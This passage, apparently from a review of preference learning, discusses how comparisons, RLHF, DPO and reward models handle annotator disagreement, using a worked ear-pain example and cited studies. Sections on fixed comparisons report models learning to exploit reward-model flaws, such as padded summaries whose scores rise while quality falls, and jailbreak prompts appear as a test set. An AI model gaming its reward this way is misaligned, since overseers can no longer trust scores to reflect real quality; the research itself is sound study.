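The vote also leaves out the judge's reason. Answer D is longer than A and asks questions. If nine doctors choose D, the reward model could learn that doctors like questions or that they like long answers, and only other pairs can show which is true. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to write down their reasons, but these were hard to use. A reward model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, while one trained only to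 name the winner scored 90.0.

The vote also doesn't show whether both answers were acceptable, as A and B are under the American guideline, or whether neither was. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences. Annotators could mark both answers as invalid, but the researchers excluded those judgements from the final preferences. Zhao and colleagues allowed ties. Even when judges can record a tie, it may not reach the reward model. Bansal and colleagues, for example, followed earlier work and removed tied pairs before training on comparisons.

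Finally, the vote doesn't record what the judge assumed about the case. Dr Cole may have chosen B because she assumed the ear had hurt for three days. A demonstration can record more than a comparison here, because a doctor who writes an answer can say "if the pain began today, wait" and explain why. A model trained on that answer learns both the advice and the reason for it.

### What a split vote can mean

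A developer with only one vote on a pair can't tell from that vote whether the doctors were divided. A unanimous panel would always produce a vote for A over B, but a panel split 6 to 4 would also produce one six times in ten. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers to a prompt. As with demonstrations, single votes by different doctors on many nearly identical prompts can reveal the 60%. For a pair unlike any other in the data, the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, as it would if everyone had agreed.

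More votes reveal the split but not its cause. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that even an unlimited number of anonymous either-or votes can't distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from wavering judges or from judges forced to choose between equals. Suppose A and B get exactly half the votes each:

| Opinions behind the even split | Two different doctors disagree | One doctor, asked twice, disagrees | Doctors who would call a tie |
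|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | None |
| Every doctor wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | None |
| Every doctor finds them equal and picks at random | 50% | 50% | All |

The votes look identical in all three rows. To tell the three explanations apart, a developer needs to ask the same doctors again, which separates lasting opinions from wavering and indifference, and to allow ties, which separates wavering from indifference.

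Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure a mixture. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and imagine each doctor's average over many repeated votes. The variance of these averages across doctors is the lasting disagreement, τ, and

$$P(\text{two doctors disagree}) - P(\text{one doctor disagrees on repeat}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the 6-to-4 case, two randomly chosen doctors disagree 48% of the time. If a single doctor asked twice also gives different answers 48% of the time, τ is 0 and the split comes entirely from individual doctors wavering. If doctors never change their minds, τ is 0.96, the highest value possible for a 6-to-4 split.

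Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on artificial data that they built to match their assumptions. They assume that a doctor's first vote doesn't affect the second, and that the two are related only through the doctor's underlying opinion. Real doctors may remember their first vote, which would make their opinions look more settled than they are. The pathologists who re-read breast biopsies waited at least nine months between readings, but a developer is unlikely to wait that long.

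A disagreement can also last because raters make different assumptions, even when their values don't differ. If Dr Cole and Dr Shah assume different things about the child, and each assumes the same thing every time, both will repeat their votes.

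## Do models trained on comparisons do better than models trained on examples?

In two early OpenAI experiments, people clearly preferred models trained on comparisons to models trained only on demonstrations. But the models also differed in how much human work went into them, whose answers they learned from and how long they trained, and any of these differences could explain part of the gain.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

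In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary, and the researchers used these summaries as demonstrations. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries. They kept about 5% for testing and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

They then showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the model being trained drifted far from the original SFT model, partly to stop it writing summaries unlike any in the reward model's training data.

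Labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it also wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of its lead over an SFT model of the same size. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

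Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons for going beyond demonstrations. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. SFT also teaches a model to imitate bad demonstrations. And during SFT the model always continues text written by a person, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered.

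The researchers found bad demonstrations in a popular dataset of news articles, which uses the highlights from news websites as example summaries. Labellers gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The opening sentences scored higher partly because they were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a correction for length. In 20 cases, labellers preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of those cases the highlights left out a key point, and in ten they added information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would make the same mistakes.

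Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44.

The experiment gave comparisons an advantage over demonstrations. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons and none on writing summaries for the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have given labellers a similar amount of time to write good demonstrations, but they considered this too expensive. The Reddit users had also never seen the labellers' instructions, which put most weight on representing the post well. Labellers judged the final summaries by much the same standard as they had used for the comparisons, so only the RLHF model had been trained on the judgements of the people evaluating it.

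### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair test of the two methods, because the same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and compared the answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. OpenAI called the finished models InstructGPT.

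Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, and they agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, whose judgements were not used in training, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons and also greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues mainly wanted to correct for GPT-3's original training, which had taught it to predict the next word of a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions. They used both demonstrations and comparisons to do this, adopting the comparison step from the summarisation work. They write that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way" to guide a model, and suggest that contractors could edit its answers or criticise them in writing.

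The two methods still had unequal resources. Contractors judged answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for, and training the largest InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model. However, the SFT model had already benefited a little from the comparisons, because the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose its final version.

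### Doctors' messages, exam questions and discharge notes

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used two small public models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B v2, on four kinds of task:

- *Classification.* The model reads a description of a patient with white blood cells in the urine and decides whether the patient also has the symptoms of a urinary tract infection.
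- *Reasoning.* The model answers questions from medical licensing exams, without seeing the multiple-choice options.
- *Summaries.* The model condenses a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences.
- *Triage.* The model reads a patient's message and decides whether it is urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

The table gives Llama3's score first and Mistral's second. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct.

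| Task | Training examples | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 300 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Reasoning (correct) | 4,095 | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
| Summaries (out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
| Triage, who replies (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |

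Mistral's SFT score for who should reply is 0.52 in the article's abstract but 0.58 in its results section. Each test set contained between 200 and 410 items.

DPO improved both models at reasoning, summarising and deciding who should reply. It improved only Llama3 at judging urgency, and neither model at classification, where SFT had left little room for improvement. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns by showing it both good and bad answers. They did not test this explanation.

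The improvement on the triage task must have come from the way DPO uses the labels, or from the second round of training, because the pairs contained no medical information that the demonstrations lacked. One physician had decided whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply to each message, and the rejected answer was simply the other option. The researchers trained each model until its error on separate examples levelled off, so more SFT of the same kind might not have helped. But SFT had barely improved on the untrained models at this task, and a better SFT recipe might have narrowed the gap.

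The rejected answers for the other tasks did add information. For an exam question, the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option, which the exam's writers had presumably made plausible. For summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred text and a weaker model, Llama2, wrote the rejected one. GPT-4 also graded the results, and may have favoured summaries that resembled its own.

No doctor in this study compared two defensible answers. The researchers also removed ambiguous patient messages, which are most likely to divide doctors. So although the study is good evidence that training on pairs can help, it provides no evidence about whether pairs help by recording disagreement.

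### A few suitable examples can be enough

On the classification task, Llama3's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.98 after SFT on only 300 examples. The rule was strict and easy to state, since the description either mentioned the symptoms or didn't. Physicians had also checked the examples and made them more varied.

On a much broader range of prompts, Ouyang and colleagues also found that having suitable examples matters more than having many. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. When contractors compared these models with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, they preferred the FLAN model only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%.

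The SFT model did better with 13,000 examples than models trained on a million from public collections, largely because its examples resembled the test. About 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or ideas, while the public collections concentrated on tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification. Both results show that SFT may do poorly because of the examples used, but neither shows that a small set of examples would be enough for the ear-pain question, where doctors might want answer D and never write it.

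### Possible causes of the gains

The three studies differ in which possible causes were present:

| Possible cause | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Savage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More human judgements than SFT had | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers from the model being trained, or earlier versions | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Several judges for most pairs | No | No | No |

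Rejected answers are the only cause present in all three. Training on a pair in which answer A beats an answer with the wrong dose makes that mistake less likely, whereas a demonstration of A doesn't single out any bad answer.

Comparisons can also yield more labels per hour. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 preference pairs, one for every possible pairing. These pairs contain less information than 36 separate judgements would, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model overfitted when they shuffled such pairs together as if they were separate judgements, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together during training. Neither OpenAI experiment measured how much an hour of comparing answers improved a model relative to an hour of writing them.

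Judging the model's own answers can also help when the model is able to write a good answer but seldom does. Suppose an SFT model gives answer D to one parent in ten. If it writes eight answers, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one is D. If a reward model scores D above the other answers, reinforcement learning can then make D the usual answer.

Stiennon and colleagues tried this kind of selection by having an SFT model write many summaries of each post and keeping the one with the highest reward. Labellers found these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning with the same average reward. Much of the gain was therefore available without further training of the language model, given a way to tell its better summaries from its worse ones.

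Given two summaries by an RLHF model, an SFT model assigned the higher probability to the one labellers preferred no more than half the time, while the reward model picked it 62% of the time. This is the most direct evidence in either OpenAI experiment that the comparisons taught something the demonstrations had not. However, Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, and labellers who wrote their own might have conveyed more of what they wanted.

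### Fixed and freshly collected comparisons

A stored set of preference pairs is as fixed as a set of demonstrations and covers only the answers that people compared. If the model learns to write a new kind of answer, the reward model has to extrapolate from votes on other answers.

That extrapolation can fail badly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against the same reward model, optimising each one harder than the last. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, but as optimisation increased, their opinion fell while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. The training had led to summaries that the reward model overrated, and the stored comparisons included none that would have corrected the error.

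New comparisons can correct flaws in the reward model that a model has learned to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of their latest models' summaries and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. The data for the last reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons in which one RLHF model had written both summaries. If a model had learned to raise its reward by padding its summaries, for example, labellers would see two padded summaries and could prefer the less padded one.

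Most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected were of answers from SFT models, though some were of answers from models that had been through reinforcement learning. So during reinforcement learning, the reward model scored InstructGPT's new answers based mainly on votes on older answers.

Basic DPO uses only the stored pairs, but in an online version the current model writes new pairs for judging as training proceeds. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out mathematically when these methods should give different results. They assume that every answer has one true score and that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. They then ask whether the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true scores, and whether the language model is flexible enough to represent the ideal way of answering. With unlimited data, the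 results are:

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the ideal answers | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| Language model cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either may do better |

DPO has an advantage in the top right because it doesn't depend on a faulty reward model. In the bottom left, RLHF learns the true scores and then finds the best answers that the limited language model can give. DPO fits the language model directly to the votes, and the model that fits them best may not have the highest average score. Shi and colleagues connect this case with work by Swamy and colleagues, who attribute RLHF's advantage to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that a model may learn to recognise a good answer more easily than to write one.

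Fresh pairs help in only some of these cases. Online DPO can beat the other two methods when the reward model and the language model are limited in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the language model is limited, online DPO can fall short of RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to choose informative pairs.

The methods can also differ when both models are flexible enough but data are scarce. Suppose an answer could have any of 1,000 features and only five of them affect its true score. Shi and colleagues show that DPO's error with *n* comparisons is at least proportional to 1,000/*n*. A reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can reduce the error to roughly 5 × ln(1,000)/*n*, or about 35/*n*. Ignoring constant factors, the reward model would need about a thirtieth as many comparisons to reach the same error.

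These results compare two ways of training on comparisons and don't include SFT, but they are relevant to the role of disagreement. The theory assumes that people have no lasting differences of opinion, because everyone's votes come from the same true scores with some random variation. The choice of method still matters under that assumption.

### Did recording disagreement help?

Both OpenAI teams tried to reduce disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers to agree with the researchers and dismissed those who performed worst. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers on a test task. Both teams usually had only one person judge each comparison.

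A single verdict would have hidden the labellers' disagreement over one pair of summaries. Both summarised a Reddit post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first said that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which wasn't quite what she had written. The second was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example because it was difficult, and it was unusual in having seven verdicts.

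The gains in InstructGPT also seem to come mainly from preferences that people shared. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. If the models had mostly learned individual labellers' quirks, they should have done much worse on the group left out.

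People may disagree most on fresh comparisons. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when they compared an SFT model's summary with a Reddit user's, but only about 65% when one RLHF model had written both. Two answers by the same improved model tend to have similar merits, so choosing between them is harder. Yet researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the original disagreement may have come from one researcher missing something, although people may also give way to each other when they discuss a case.

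When Stiennon and colleagues left out verdicts in which labellers had little confidence, the reward model became less accurate. Leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help either. Contested verdicts might contain useful information, but each removal also made the dataset smaller, and a reward model usually improves with more data, even if some of it is noisy.

None of these studies varied the amount of recorded disagreement while keeping the prompts and the labelling effort the same, so they do not show that recording disagreement caused the gains. An experiment could test this by having ten doctors vote on each of 1,000 pairs of answers. One model would learn from all 10,000 votes. A second would learn from the same pairs after the researchers changed every minority vote to match the majority, so that a 6-to-4 split became 10 to 0. A third could learn from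 demonstrations that took the doctors as many hours to write as they spent voting.

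## Does a reward model keep the disagreement or erase it?

A reward model can represent a 6-to-4 vote quite well by scoring answer A slightly above answer B. Whether the finished language model reflects that vote depends on what developers do with the votes before training, how well one score per answer fits the votes, and how strongly the developers then optimise the language model for that score.

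### Majority voting

When several people have judged the same pair, developers commonly train on the majority verdict, a practice Zhang and colleagues describe as standard. Ten votes that split 6 to 4 become one record that A beat B, the same record a unanimous vote would produce. For the ten separate votes, the best-fitting difference in score was 0.41. The single record has no best-fitting difference, because the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. The gap therefore keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

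The exaggeration is milder if panels are small and their members change. Suppose that 60% of all doctors prefer A, that many parents send similar messages about ear pain, and that the developers pick a new panel at random for each message:

| Doctors on each panel | Panels with a majority for A | Best-fitting difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.8 |
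| 25 | 85% | 1.7 |

So the more judges a developer pays for, the more a majority vote exaggerates the result. Training on every vote separately avoids this.

### One score for every answer

Even if developers keep every vote, one score per answer may not fit them all. The scores fitted earlier to two of the votes predicted that D would beat B 93% of the time. Suppose the ten doctors then compare D with B, and nine prefer D. This could happen if one doctor dislikes answers that open with questions and chooses any direct advice over D, while the other nine always choose D. D then beats A and B by 9 to 1 each. To fit both results, D must score 2.20 above A and 2.20 above B, which makes A and B equal. But fitting the 6-to-4 vote requires A to score 0.41 above B, so no set of scores fits all three votes exactly.

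*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what training recovers in such cases. If *p* is the share of judges who prefer the first answer in a pair and *q* is the share that the scores predict, the mismatch on that pair is the *KL divergence*:

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training a reward model minimises the average mismatch, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. The developers' choice of which pairs to show therefore affects the scores, even with the doctors' opinions held fixed:

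| Pair | Doctors' votes | Best fit, all pairs compared equally often | Best fit, D's pairs compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| D over A | 90% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| D over B | 90% | 91.5% | 90.6% |

The errors in the third column are small. In the last column, the model predicts an almost even split between A and B, because getting D's pairs right reduces the loss more.

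The fit can also fail completely. Suppose that one doctor ranks the answers A, B, D, a second ranks them B, D, A, and a third ranks them D, A, B. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, each by two votes to one. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so the scores don't distinguish three doctors with firm opinions from three who choose at random.

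One score per answer fits exactly only when the odds multiply, which here would have required D to beat B by 13.5 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues show that this condition holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are statistically independent, as when someone draws one from a pile of good answers and the other from a pile of bad ones. They suggest checking for strong violations, which could arise if people write the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

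More data doesn't remove the error that comes from giving each response a single score. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of votes with the same best-fitting scores, but those scores could match only one set exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted vote shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that could be matched, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the set that couldn't. The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases, so most of the remaining error for the set that couldn't be matched came from the limits of a single score.

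In another simulation, answers with nearly equal scores were the hardest to rank correctly from a small sample. A 6-to-4 vote is therefore harder to learn than a 9-to-1 vote, even when the formula fits both.

### How optimisation sharpens a narrow vote

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually a number, β, multiplied by the KL divergence between the new model's probabilities and the old ones. The probabilities that achieve the best trade-off between score and penalty are

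$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the answer's score. The formula multiplies each starting probability by the exponential term, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the score difference between A and B is 0.41, the formula multiplies the starting odds of A against B by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when β is 0.1. If the model gives only these two answers, the results are:

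| β | Share of A, if the model started at 50% | Share of A, if it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

If the two answers start out equally likely, the model reproduces the doctors' 60/40 split only when β is 1. If they don't, β would have to offset the model's starting preference exactly, and a developer has no particular reason to choose that value. A smaller β is attractive because it lets the model move further from bad habits, such as inventing facts. But it sharpens a 60/40 split equally whether 40% of judges missed a mistake or the judges disagree about values.

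Direct preference optimisation has the same property because its loss comes from the same formula. For the ten votes, with β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the loss is also lowest when the model gives A 98% of the time.

Sharpening does less harm when the model can also write an answer that most judges like. If D scores 2.38, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0, and β is 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities would almost always write D. Parents would hear about both options, and nine doctors in ten would approve of that answer.

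These figures describe the end point of ideal training. In practice, training may stop well short of it, or the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Still, sharpening could be one reason language models gave nearly uniform answers to the VALUEPRISM dilemmas.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The doctor who dislikes questions appears in the data only as a few dissenting votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the model trained on that judgement. Examples include Dr Cole's memory of mastoiditis, her assumption that the ear has hurt for three days, a lapse of attention on a Friday, and the instructions she received about how to judge.

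Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling combines judgements from different hidden contexts in the same way as an old voting rule, the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. The theorem says that the reward model's scores put the answers in order of their Borda counts. It assumes that:

- there are unlimited votes, and judges compare every pair equally often;
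- each judge picks whichever answer is worth more in their own context, and ties split evenly;
- the reward model can give any answer any score, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite.

In the ear-pain votes, D wins 90% of the votes against each rival, A averages 35% and B averages 25%, so the order is D, A, B. That order looks sensible, but an answer's Borda count also depends on which rivals it faces. If D is replaced by C, a copy of B that leaves out pain relief, the six doctors who favour waiting rank the answers A, B, C, and the four who favour antibiotics rank them B, C, A.

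| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, and the fitted scores predict that 58% of doctors would choose it over A, although six in ten actually prefer A. Nobody wants C, but including it gives B easy wins that A doesn't get. Strong optimisation would then produce a model that recommends antibiotics against the majority's advice.

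The same example shows why judges might vote dishonestly, a known weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the six doctors who favour waiting pretend to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%.

### When the majority has less at stake

A reward model can predict every vote correctly and still favour the answer that is worse on average. Suppose that one child in five has a condition, such as an immune deficiency, that makes waiting dangerous, and the parent's message doesn't mention it. Each vote comes from the child's own doctor, who knows the history. The values are invented:

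| Children | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 80% | 1 | 0.9 |
| With the condition | 20% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A wins 80% of the votes, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or 1.39. If β is 0.1 and both responses start out equally likely, training raises the odds in favour of A to about a million to one. Most children gain 0.1 from this, while those with the condition lose 0.9.

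The votes alone could not have revealed the problem. If B were worth only 0.1 to children with the condition, their doctors would still prefer it to A and the vote would still be 80 to 20, but B's average value would be 0.74 and A would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always order answers by their average value, even with unlimited data. Asking about the condition would solve the problem in the original example, where a model that recommended A or B based on the reply would average 0.98, minus any trouble the question caused.

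Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot for American students applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If developers train on everyone's votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms the low-income students who needed to know about it.

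They also ran a simulation in which answers lay on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its position on the scale. An answer above 0.8 was worth twice its position in half of all contexts and nothing in the other half, so its average value was still its position. An answer at 0.9 has the same Borda count as one at 0.4, because it wins nearly all its comparisons in half of the contexts and almost none in the other half. The scores from standard training closely followed the Borda counts and differed from the average values.

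Their evidence from real data comes from a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected. For one half, judges chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the other half, they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't know which instruction applied to a given pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, and on ordinary prompts:

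| Trained on | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness votes halved the first figure, but it was still nearly seven times as high as for the model trained on harmlessness alone. Discarding the helpfulness data would not have been a good solution, because the harmlessness model did no better than guessing on helpfulness. The developers wanted a model that would help with ordinary requests and be cautious with dangerous ones, but the single score traded the two aims against each other.

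### What reward models do with divided pairs

In principle, a reward model could reflect disagreement over a pair of answers by giving them nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models do this. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two sets of everyday prompts, once with the majority's verdicts and once with every judge's verdict. They tested each model on 500 new pairs from the same dataset.

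For HelpSteer2 they also tried *regression*, in which the reward model predicts the judges' 1-to-5 ratings directly instead of learning from comparisons. When they trained it on combined ratings, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was:

| Test pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed: no judge rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Tied: most judges called it a tie | 0.86 |
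| Divided: judges preferred different answers | 1.22 |
| Strongly divided: some significantly preferred each answer | 1.34 |

The reward gap for strongly divided pairs was closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to zero. It should have been near zero if it reflected how divided people were. Zhang and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry models favoured one response about as strongly in divided pairs as in agreed ones, even when trained on every verdict.

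Training on every verdict made the models less confident in general, but it did not teach them which pairs warranted less confidence. On agreed pairs in MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority verdicts gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for a model trained on every verdict. On tied pairs, the figure fell from 66% to 58%. The changes in HelpSteer2 were smaller, from 75% to 72% on agreed pairs and from 67% to 63% on tied pairs.

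Another test uses two pairs of responses, one that people strongly disagreed about and one that they agreed on. It checks whether the reward model scores the two responses closer together in the pair people disagreed about. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset and method | Trained on | Picks the answer judges preferred | Identifies the divided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | Majority verdicts | 66.3% | 45.8% |
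| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | Every verdict | 64.8% | 43.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | Majority verdicts | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | Every verdict | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| HelpSteer2, regression | Combined ratings | 66.9% | 48.8% |
| HelpSteer2, regression | Every rating | 67.5% | 48.1% |

All six models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying divided pairs. Their accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly depended on which verdicts they were trained on, and with 500 test pairs the differences could easily be due to chance. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore see no reason to keep the minority's votes.

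Keeping the votes is thus not enough for a standard reward model to detect disagreement on new pairs. One likely reason is that a small gap in scores has to represent both "these answers are equally good" and "people disagree strongly about these answers". When people disagree strongly, the answers are often very different, such as a refusal and a full reply, and a model that has learned even a slight general preference for one type will score them far apart. Reward models that output a distribution of scores were better at identifying pairs that people disagreed on, so the text of the answers does contain some clues about disagreement.

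The problem also appears in Skywork-Reward, a much larger public reward model from 2024 that the researchers did not train themselves. When most MultiPref judges had called a pair a tie, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of being preferred, on average.

### Acceptable answers that don't win

Optimisation can also drop an answer that most people would accept, because another answer scores a little higher. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how often that would happen. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either year can be reasonable, depending on which event the person has in mind.

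Twenty Malaysians took part in the study. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, and each came with three answers written by language models. For each prompt, three participants marked as many of the answers acceptable as they liked. After the researchers removed faulty or incomplete prompts, 107 remained.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of participants. Chua and colleagues then counted what would remain if a developer kept only the most widely accepted answer to each prompt:

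| Answer | Prompts it would win | Prompts where a majority accepted it | Share of its acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 79 | 30% |
| Second | 36 | 80 | 55% |
| Third | 14 | 73 | 80% |

The first answer appears dominant if we count wins, but a majority accepted the second answer about as often. The way the researchers broke ties may explain some of that apparent dominance, since 44 of the prompts had no single winner.

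In an example about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice about workplace communication. Two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between Malay as the national language and the norms of private business. Keeping only a single winner would have discarded this second answer.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce, because participants were lenient. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If every verdict had been random, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Several answers had unanimous support on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The study is good evidence that people often accept more than one answer, but weak evidence that they agree on which ones.

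A participant also isn't always worse off when an answer they accepted loses. Someone who accepts both answers about Malay at work, for example, is content with either. In the published counts, participants accepted the winning answer 286 times out of 321, or 89% of the time. That figure overstates support for the winners, because the same three verdicts were used both to choose each winner and to measure its support. Random verdicts would have given about 86%. More participants per prompt would show how many people a single winner leaves unsatisfied.

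Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. One trained on these verdicts would not necessarily discard the runners-up, since it could score an answer that everyone accepted only slightly above one that two in three people accepted. The runners-up would mostly be lost later, when optimisation made the model being trained almost certain to give the higher-scoring answer.

### Why combine the votes at all?

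Averaging is the right response to disagreement that comes from noise. Suppose A really is better than B, and each doctor, reading in a hurry, notices this 70% of the time. One doctor's vote is then wrong 30% of the time, but the majority vote of nine independent doctors is wrong only about 10% of the time. The dissenting votes are mistakes made in haste, so there is no reason to preserve them as a separate point of view.

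Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose an answer's worth to a judge is its average value plus a random variation, and the variations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution. Then, except for some unusual distributions, standard training with unlimited data ranks the answers by their average value. Occasion noise may come close to meeting these conditions. The case of the children with an unstated illness does not meet them, because the illness changes A's value but not B's.

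The theorem supports averaging but not majority voting. Training on all nine doctors' votes also averages out their errors and preserves the difference between a 5-to-4 result and a 9-to-0 one.

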